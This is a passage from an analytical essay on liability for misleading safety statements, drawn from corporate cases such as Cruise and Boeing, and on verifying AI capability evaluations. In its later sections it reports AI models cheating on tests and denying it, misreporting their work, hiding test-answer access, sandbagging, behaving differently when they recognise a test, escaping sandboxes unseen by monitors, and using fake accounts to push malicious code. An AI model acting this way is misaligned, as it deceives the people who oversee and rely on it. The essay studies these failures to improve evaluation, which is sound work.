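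Cruise planned to play the video and let the officials ask questions. In the briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, Wood, who had a poor internet connection, paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although some of them had called it "the biggest issue" while preparing for the meeting. Cruise didn't tell California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about the dragging either.

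NHTSA also required written reports describing what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first one, and said later that he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft to two lawyers and the communications director. They made small changes, such as replacing "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody pointed out that the draft left out the dragging. About two hours before the paralegal filed the report, engineers had shown a chart of the car's movements to senior staff, including the chief executive and the deputy counsel for regulation.

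NHTSA expects an update ten days after a crash, and Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether there was anything to add. He asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and particularly on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news of the incident either, found nothing new in the incident database, and filed the same account again without a lawyer reading it. By then *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise described the dragging in a separate recall report on November 2, but did not add it to its crash reports until November 3, after GM had pressed it to do so.

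Cruise's communications staff wrote a statement for journalists overnight saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, which they believed was true. At a 6:45 meeting that morning, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his communications chief discussed correcting the company's public account and decided not to. Cruise kept giving journalists the false version into the afternoon.

### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

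Cruise's law firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and hostility towards regulators, and found that no single person was responsible for telling officials the full story. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which would be strange if Cruise were trying to hide what the video showed. But two senior employees had reportedly been relieved that the DMV missed the dragging.

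Cruise later accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a $500,000 fine and a compliance programme.

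No trial tested either conclusion. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and heard only from their side, while a company facing prosecution may admit intent because doing so ends the case cheaply. The two conclusions can also be partly compatible, because under American law a company can be criminally liable for what one employee intended.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise for incomplete reports, without finding that Cruise had acted intentionally or carelessly. NHTSA did assert that Cruise knew its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian when it filed the reports. NHTSA had received the video before the first report arrived, but still expected the report to be complete. By analogy, an AI developer should not assume that giving a regulator its raw test logs makes up for a misleading summary.

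These penalties were a small part of what Cruise lost. Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024) reports that Cruise also settled with the pedestrian for at least $8 million, fired nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce. The DMV suspended its driverless permit, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Some of this would have happened even if Cruise had reported the crash honestly, but the DMV's suspension order cited the missing information.

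Luu thinks the conduct the law firm condemned was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most companies' conduct. Luu may be right, but the court in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* held that an industry's habits do not decide what is reasonable. Luu's view also suggests that AI developers, which draw staff and customs from the same industry, should not assume they would have behaved better.

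### Why "Level 4" was riskier than "fully driverless"

GM's investors sued over the accident and over earlier statements about Cruise's technology, in a case first known as *Shamoon v. GM*. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which of their legal claims could continue, assuming for that purpose that their allegations were true. FindLaw reproduces the ruling as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

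GM and Cruise had called the cars "fully driverless". The investors argued that this meant the cars drove without human help, when in fact remote staff often assisted them. Judge Kumar dismissed all of these claims because the companies had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the vehicle, and had disclosed the remote staff.

The companies had also described the cars as "Level 4", a term from an engineering society's scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and must bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. According to the complaint, remote staff directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and cars regularly stalled in traffic. If so, the cars did not meet the definition. The judge let the claim proceed against Cruise, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West.

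Vogt and West had allegedly received monthly figures on remote assistance and briefings on the most serious safety risks. Judge Kumar found this enough to suggest scienter, at least in the form of recklessness. She also found that Vogt's handling of the press statements after the crash was enough to infer scienter. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and received regular updates, but the investors had not shown that she saw the facts that contradicted the "Level 4" claim.

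She rejected the challenge to another claim, that the cars were "safer than a human driver", because the complaint gave no figures for human drivers. An investor who challenged a developer's claim to have the safest model on the market could face the same difficulty.

A capability threshold is more like "Level 4", which has a set definition, than "fully driverless". Once the hypothetical developer has defined its biological-weapons threshold as 50% on a particular test, a court can check a claim of "below the threshold" against the score. If the framework defines a threshold in words, such as the ability to replace a scarce expert, a court can still check the claim against that definition, though less easily.

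In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) similarly advise AI companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That may protect a company in court, but it would leave readers with less information about dangerous models. Large developers can also follow this advice only in part, because their frameworks must describe their thresholds. Pao, Brien and Quinn also advise companies to record the factual basis for each claim before making it, which has no such drawback.

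The judge has since dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because other people had made the statements at issue, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers. Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023), a running record of the case, shows that the investors were still pursuing it in June 2026, when they asked the judge to certify it as a class action. No court has found that Cruise committed securities fraud.

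### Boeing: a reassurance from the top

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Soon afterwards, Boeing concluded in an internal safety review that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and its engineers began redesigning the software.

On November 27, Boeing issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The release highlighted parts of an Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, but left out the internal review and the redesign. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved it. According to the SEC, he and the company knew about the safety issue at the time.

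A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. About six weeks later Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the plane's certification, although he and Boeing knew of information that called parts of the process into question.

The SEC brought the case under provisions that require only negligence. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's account describes people who knew more than they told the public, so the SEC probably chose negligence because it was easiest to prove and settle. SB 53's exception would not help a developer in a similar case, because an executive who leaves out a known danger to reassure the public would struggle to show either good faith or reasonableness.

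An earlier failure occurred lower in the company. In a separate criminal settlement in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how MCAS worked. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, and prosecutors never charged the other.

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. To hold directors liable, shareholders have to show bad faith rather than just carelessness.

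In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claims against the directors proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that management had no fixed duty to report on it. They also alleged that after the Lion Air crash, the directors accepted management's assurances and treated the matter largely as a public relations problem.

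The board's public statements counted against it. Its lead director had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. The judge found that the complaint adequately showed these accounts to be false. She reasoned that directors who made up accounts of safety oversight must have known that they should have been providing it. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

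Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its directors have the same duty. Catastrophic risk is arguably as central to a frontier developer as crashes are to an aircraft maker, but no court appears to have applied the Boeing decision to AI. A board could reduce its legal risk by putting safety on its regular agenda and keeping minutes that support its public statements about its oversight.

### SolarWinds: a web page and the slides that contradicted it

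SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. From 2017 it published a security statement on its website, describing strong passwords and tight limits on which employees could reach sensitive systems. In December 2020 it learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which about 18,000 customers had installed.

In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who had been the company's vice president of security when it published the statement. The SEC alleged that Brown approved the statement and sent it to customers. It quoted a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access "not very secure", and another in which Brown called access to critical systems "inappropriate". If these allegations are right, Brown knew that parts of the statement were false.

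In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the fraud claim over the security statement continue, because its descriptions of passwords and access were specific enough to be false. He dismissed claims over blog posts and press releases that praised the company's security in general terms. Judge Kumar later drew roughly the same distinction between defined and loose terms.

The judge also dismissed the charge that SolarWinds had inadequate disclosure controls. The company had a system for rating security incidents and sending the serious ones to its executives. Staff had allegedly rated two incidents in 2020 too low, so the executives did not hear about them. The judge held that mistakes in applying a system do not by themselves show that the system was defective. First American had paid to settle a similar charge, but its failure was easier to blame on its system. An AI developer could rely on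 the SolarWinds ruling if its staff misjudged one anomaly, but not if it had no procedure for anomalies.

SolarWinds argued that internal complaints about security were a normal part of improving it and did not prove the published statement false. No court ruled on that argument. On November 20, 2025, the SEC agreed to dismiss the case permanently, saying the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. SolarWinds paid no penalty to the SEC, though it had already settled with investors for $26 million.

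The argument deserves some weight because good security and evaluation teams are always writing down weaknesses. If courts treated every critical internal document as proof of fraud, companies would tell staff to stop writing them. The fairer test is whether an internal document contradicts a particular published sentence. A company with decent access controls could still write "We should improve our access controls", but a finding that most staff had administrator rights would contradict a published claim that it restricts access tightly.

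### Facebook and General Electric: wrong answers to a regulator

The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for two wrong answers about WhatsApp, one in its merger notification form and one in reply to a follow-up question. Both concerned whether Facebook could reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The problem emerged in 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

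The Commission called the breach at least negligent because Facebook's staff knew that matching was possible, and the company knew that the answer mattered to the review and that it had to answer correctly. The Commission did not have to identify a person who knew all of this and lied. The wrong answers were a breach even though they had not changed the outcome, since the Commission had considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts and had still approved the merger.

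In January 2017 General Electric (GE) sought the European Commission's approval to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of turbine blades. GE told the Commission that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from someone outside GE that the company was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. GE withdrew its notification and filed a corrected version eleven days later, and the Commission approved the deal in March.

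GE corrected its answer quickly, but the Commission still fined it €52 million in 2019 for negligently supplying incorrect information. The correction did not excuse the error because the wrong answer had affected both GE's own review and the Commission's review of a merger between two of GE's competitors, which required an accurate picture of the market.

This reasoning would also fit the EU AI Act's fines for misleading information. It would fit the hypothetical developer less well than Facebook or GE, because nobody on the developer's staff knew the true answer.

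### Where the truth was

| Statement | Who had the truth | Fault standard | Penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's reports to NHTSA | Over 100 employees, but not the drafter | None for the civil penalty; intent for the criminal charge | $1.5 million and $500,000 |
| Cruise's account to journalists | The chief executive | Scienter | Lawsuit continuing |
| Boeing's press release | The chief executive, according to the SEC | Negligence | $200 million, plus $1 million from Muilenburg |
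| Boeing's claims about its board's oversight | The directors, allegedly | Bad faith | $237.5 million |
| SolarWinds' security statement | The executive who approved it, allegedly | Scienter for the main fraud claim | None to the SEC; $26 million to investors |
| Facebook's answers | Staff who knew that matching was possible | Intent or negligence | €110 million |
| GE's answer | Staff who were offering the turbine | Intent or negligence | €52 million |

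The degree of fault does not reliably predict the size of the penalty. Boeing paid the SEC 400 times as much for negligence as Cruise paid in its criminal case for an offence involving intent. The company's size and the amount of harm seem to have mattered more.

No row describes an error that nobody at the company could have corrected. Such errors may not be rare, though, because investigators are more likely to pursue a case when they find a message showing that someone knew, and an honest mistake that nobody noticed may never become public. The hypothetical scoring fault falls between these two kinds of case, because one person had a clue but nobody had worked out what was wrong.

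### What would have stopped each error?

Cruise should have assigned someone who had attended one of that morning's meetings to check its reports for missing facts. NHTSA's form explicitly asked for details of what happened after the crash, so a reviewer who knew about the dragging would have noticed that the draft left out what the car did after it first stopped. Many people already knew about the dragging, so the omission could have been caught at the time. It is easier to forgive in the first report, which was due within a day, during a crisis, than in a report more than a week later.

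GE could have sent its draft answer to the staff who sold offshore turbines. That check would have taken little effort and was obvious in advance, since those staff were the most likely to know what GE was offering. Facebook could have asked its engineers, though the word "reliably" left more room for honest disagreement. Facebook later linked the accounts, which makes its 2014 answer look worse than it may have looked then. The Commission avoided most of this hindsight problem by relying on what staff knew at the time.

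SolarWinds could have compared its web page with its latest internal assessment every year and changed whatever no longer matched. A careful company could have seen the need for that before any attack. People rely on hindsight when they read the old slides as predictions of the Russian hack. Judge Engelmayer rejected the SEC's challenge to the company's post-attack disclosures partly because the challenge relied on hindsight.

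More checking would not have helped with Boeing's press release or Cruise's account to journalists, because the person with the final say already knew what was missing. Someone else, such as a safety officer or a lawyer with direct access to the board, needed the power to block those statements. Boeing could have recognized the problem with its press release while investigators were still working out exactly why the Lion Air plane had crashed, because it was calling the plane safe while redesigning part of it for safety reasons.

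It is harder to judge whether a board safety committee would have prevented Boeing's earlier failure with the FAA. A committee might have asked about MCAS before the first crash, but Boeing's technical pilots had kept the regulator from understanding the system and might have done the same with the directors. The lack of a committee was a visible defect at the time, but the belief that one would have found this fault depends heavily on hindsight.

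## How should a developer verify an evaluation before relying on it?

Cruise and General Electric could have avoided their errors by asking the right employee. But nobody at the hypothetical developer knew the true score, so the developer had to check the evaluation.

Most of the checks are ordinary laboratory practice, and the check that would have caught the scoring fault takes a biologist less than two hours. Some doubts will remain after every check, and a developer can address them only by making more limited claims about the results.

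### Was it the right model?

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at several points during training, and they often keep a version for testing that has no safeguards. A score from one version may not hold for another. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Mythos Preview that all results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise.

Outsiders still confused two versions of that model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some testers had benchmarked an earlier version, whose hacking ability was very close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, so people who considered the two companies' models equal were right only about the earlier version. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to show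 the difference, with both models scoring near the maximum.

METR (2026) guarded against this in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It published its summary on November 9 but dated its observations to September 23 and identified the snapshot as "Model 3 Early", the name used in its longer report on Anthropic.

The hypothetical developer should check that the model version number, standing instructions, tools and safeguards in its test log match those it plans to release. If anything important differs, the developer should run the test again or tell readers which version it tested.

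### Did the software mark the answers correctly?

A careful-looking report would give the hypothetical score with a margin of error. The usual formula for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.31 and n = 200, the margin is 6.4 percentage points, which gives a range of about 25% to 37%. The threshold of 50% is three margins away, so an executive who saw "31%, plus or minus 6" would probably stop worrying.

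The margin of error is falsely reassuring. Its formula measures how much the score might have changed with a different set of 200 similar questions, and it assumes the software marked every answer correctly. The scoring fault moved the result by 27 points, more than four times the margin. A bigger test would have been even more misleading, because with 2,000 questions and the same fault, the margin would shrink to about 2 points around the same wrong score.

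As noted earlier, having a biologist regrade ten of the 138 rejected answers, chosen at random, would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The exact chance depends on the 84 answers that were really wrong. The chance that the first answer drawn is really wrong is 84/138, or 61%. That leaves 83 wrong answers among 137, so the chance for the second is 83/137, and so on. The biologist misses the fault only if all ten are really wrong:

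84/138 × 83/137 × 82/136 × … × 75/129 ≈ 0.0056

The chance of missing it is therefore about one in 179. On average, about four of the ten answers would turn out to be right, so the problem would not look like an isolated error.

The company in *P and M Supplies* lost its toy-safety case because it could not justify the size of its sample. An AI developer can justify its sample size by working out the smallest fault that would change its conclusion. The hypothetical model needed 38 more correct answers to reach the threshold, so the sample should be large enough to catch a fault affecting that many answers.

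| Right answers marked wrong | True score | Chance that 10 regraded answers miss the fault | Chance that 20 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.5% | 68% | 45% |
| 38 | 50% | 3.5% | 0.09% |
| 54 | 58% | 0.6% | 0.002% |

A sample of twenty answers is better than one of ten because it almost always reveals a fault big enough to matter. Either sample would often miss a fault that affected only five answers, but that fault would leave the model well below the threshold.

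The sample has to be random. If the fault affects only long answers and a busy employee picks ten short ones, the arithmetic no longer applies. The biologist also should not know how the software marked each answer. Mixing in some answers that the software accepted would help hide its marks and reveal whether it had also accepted wrong answers.

If checking an answer takes ten minutes, the biologist can check ten in an hour and forty minutes. Once the biologist finds one that the software wrongly rejected, the developer should regrade the rest. Checking all 138 would take 23 hours, or about three working days, and the developer had eight days between the engineer's log entry and publication.

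At $300 an hour, regrading ten answers costs $500, which is less than the lowest expected loss ($1,000) in the earlier calculation based on Learned Hand's formula. A careful developer would therefore regrade a sample of answers for every result that determines whether a threshold has been crossed, even if no one had reported a problem.

### What did the model do during the test?

A score does not show how the model got it. The model may have refused a question, run out of time, lost access to a tool or cheated, so someone needs to read the transcripts, which record everything it wrote and did.

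Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to verify an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

Skimming the transcripts can also mislead. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 in which the automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so honest that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solution did. A reviewer therefore has to check the model's account of its work against the work itself.

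A transcript in which a careful reader finds nothing suspicious is still useful evidence, but weaker than it used to be. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

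### Contamination and elicitation

Contamination happens when a model has seen a test's questions or answers in advance. It usually raises the score, so on a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is less worrying for a developer that wants to say its model is below a threshold.

A test can also understate what a model can do. If a developer uses the test's questions in safety training, the model may learn to refuse or fail them while still answering similar ones. The developer should search its training data for the questions, then write new ones of equal difficulty and compare the scores. If the hypothetical model had scored 31% on the old questions and 55% on new ones, the old test would no longer have measured what the framework was supposed to limit.

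Models can also find answers during a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face partly because they expected to find the answers there, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes a case where the model hid that it had accessed the correct answer. The developer therefore needs to check which files and websites the model opened.

With elicitation, the developer's main task is to record the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time and money spent, and whether safeguards were on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that reporting results only from models with safeguards can make those models seem less dangerous than they would be once someone found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak).

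The record should also show how the score changed as the testers improved their methods. If the hypothetical score had risen from 22% to 27% and then to 31% over three rounds of work, more work might have raised it further. If three more rounds had added nothing, the developer could be more confident that 31% was near the model's limit on that test.

### Would another run or another team get the same result?

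Models often give different answers to the same question, so the score from a single run depends partly on chance. Suppose half of the variation in the hypothetical test's score came from this inconsistency and half from the choice of questions. Running all 200 questions five times would cut the margin of error from 6.4 points to about 5. More runs could not bring it below about 4.5, because the questions would stay the same.

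Repeated attempts can also change what a score means. A model with a 31% chance of answering a question correctly has an 84% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.69⁵). Someone trying to build a weapon can ask five times, though they would still need to recognise the right answer. A developer should state whether its score counts one attempt or the best of several.

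Repeating the hypothetical test would not have exposed the scoring fault, because five runs through the same software would all have scored near 31%. A second team should therefore write its own scoring software or mark a sample by hand. This is too much work for every figure in a system card, but it is worth doing for a result that determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

Another group can agree with a developer's finding without having reproduced it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic described METR's findings on automated AI research as consistent with its own. METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background information on trends and earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from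 the evidence, but if one of the 212 scores had been wrong, its review might easily have repeated the error.

### What counts as passing?

The developer should decide what result would cross a threshold before it sees any scores. It might treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole 95% range falls below 50%. On a test of 200 questions, the model would then pass only if it answered 86 or fewer correctly. A score of 45% would count as crossing, because its range runs from about 38% to 52%. The hypothetical model would have passed with its recorded 62 correct answers, so even a strict rule depends on correct scoring.

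Real thresholds are often less precise. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts. He complains, however, that readers cannot tell what higher numbers would have crossed it.

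Anthropic could write down in advance which combination of results would change its conclusion, even if no single number captures expert judgement. One example is a feasibility score of 6 on a plan written by people without specialist training. If that result then occurred, the company would have to explain any decision to treat the model as below the threshold.

### Can a model recognise a test?

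All these checks depend on the model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. For the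 older Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29%, but this is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so the three figures do not form a trend.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card contains little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate more than they need to know how often the model suspects a test.

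peralice tried a simple way to measure the effect, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The sentence might also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which would make the drop less sinister. Even so, a developer could easily run its own behavioural tests with and without such a sentence. If the rates differed as much as Fable 5.2's did, publishing only the 7% would mislead readers.

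An improvement is also hard to explain when models can tell they are being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognise the test. Until someone settles that, a developer can report the improvement but should not attribute it to training.

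A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. A developer should therefore be more willing to discount a good result than a bad one.

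A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for this. The hypothetical developer could compare its model's score on biological weapons with its score on harmless biology of similar difficulty. A large gap might mean sandbagging, or only that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, and the developer should find out which.

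### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

Suppose a developer runs a model 200 times and never sees it attempt sabotage. The true rate could still be 1.5%, because a model with that rate would get through 200 runs without an attempt about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a million uses, that rate would mean 15,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model does not behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

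Upper limits on ability are also difficult to establish. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR failed to find one and would have needed more hard tasks to do so. Drawing on other evidence as well, it concluded only that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

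Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, think that more tests would not be enough, because a model that hides a goal during testing can produce exactly the same outputs as a model that never had the goal. No study of outputs alone can then tell them apart. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability and can set limits on bias or robustness, but cannot establish that it has no hidden objective or never deceives.

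They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify the step from the result to the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. They also argue that verifying the catastrophic-risk claims made under SB 53 would require access to a model's internals, which independent testers do not have.

SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden goals, so a developer that cannot support a broad claim can lawfully make a narrower one. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law's wording even if outsiders cannot verify the underlying claim.

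Their argument is also strongest if models hide their goals perfectly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and a test would expose such a goal half the time. A clean result would lower the chance to about 5%, whereas a test that could never expose the goal would leave it at 10%. There is some evidence that models do not hide perfectly. In AISI's simulated sandboxes, the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Behavioural tests can therefore reduce doubt about a model without removing it, although nobody knows the real probabilities.

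Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in one set of tests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They do not think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 answers would raise nearly 1,100 alarms, and fewer than 100 would be real. Staff could investigate those alarms, but the probe alone would not justify a claim that the model never deceives.

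The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that testing before release is necessary but wants control to depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. These measures would help a developer discover that a safety claim was wrong, but they cannot support the claim when the developer publishes it, before the model is in wide use.

Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept behavioural tests as evidence of narrow limits on capability. The hypothetical developer is claiming only such a limit when it reports that the model scored below 50% on a particular test. But Seth and Sankarapu's objection applies in full if the developer writes that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

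### Do published system cards meet reporting standards?

Researchers have proposed reporting standards besides STREAM, but SB 53 does not require developers to follow any of them. *EvalCards* (2025), which is more general, points out that the traditional model card, an early form of standard documentation, does not tell developers how to link each ability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring settings used to measure it. A reader may therefore see a score without knowing how the company produced it.

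Despite its similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a separate project that brings together published results and tracks how complete the reporting is. It relies on a community database, so it misses results that nobody has added. The project could link to audit records and to registers of developers' testing plans, filed before testing, once those systems exist. A dated plan would help prove that a developer chose its pass mark before seeing the score.

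Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Developers would normally publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and version numbers that others need to rerun a test. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material to confidential reviewers instead. If they could do neither, they could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or safe to release. The same rule would suit system cards. Developers could reasonably object that publishing biological-weapons questions might help attackers, but under this rule they could keep the questions secret and either show them to reviewers or make a weaker claim.

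Current reporting usually falls short. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 out of 100. Six major developers scored zero on disclosing basic model information, and none adequately reported how far their training data overlapped with their tests, so outsiders could not properly check for contamination. The index covers many kinds of openness, so it does not show what share of system cards meets a standard such as STREAM. Some companies may also have improved since 2025.

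Outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's work even when the developer is relatively open. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a long technical report and a risk assessment, and independent groups published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues still found that third parties could not reproduce the safety results, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

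### Making the claim fit the evidence

Anthropic narrowed several claims about Mythos Preview three days after publishing them. The changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that red-teamers had attacked one key component of Anthropic's monitoring system, not the whole system. It also clarifies that some statements about risk apply only to problems like those already found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks, as readers might have thought. A reviewer could have caught both ambiguities before publication by asking exactly what the testers had tested.

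A developer should also check which runs a percentage counts. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in about 16% of all runs there. Either figure, though accurate, could mislead readers if a developer published it without explaining which runs it counted.

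Developers should state doubts close to the conclusion they affect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into separate claims with different levels of confidence, so critics can challenge one step at a time. But Anthropic acknowledges only on page 68, long after the executive summary, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Many readers will see only the summary, so it should also include any doubt that could change the conclusion.

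The table applies this to the hypothetical developer, assuming for the sake of argument that 31% had been the correct score.

| Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run, with unchecked scoring | "Our software recorded a score of 31%; we have not yet verified it." |
| The right version and a regraded sample | "This version scored 31% on our 200-question test, with one attempt per question." |
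| Also strong elicitation, repeat runs and a second team with its own scoring | "In our tests, this version stayed below our 50% threshold." |
| Also realistic trials with specialists and novices | "We think it unlikely that this version could replace a weapons expert." |
| Any amount of behavioural testing | Never "This model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon." |

A narrower claim can still be precise. For example, "This version scored 31% on 200 questions, with one attempt per question" is a weaker claim about safety than a general assurance that the result was acceptable, but it gives an expert enough information to start asking questions.

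## What internal controls and sign-off chain would show reasonable care?

Developers' published rules mostly cover whether to train or release a model. They contain much less about how to check the statements in a system card, and no law prescribes such a check. Older cases suggest that a court would look for evidence behind each factual claim and a way for warnings to reach someone who can stop publication. A developer with working controls of this kind would probably qualify for California's good-faith exception even if it published a false score, though no court appears to have applied the exception yet.

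### What developers do now

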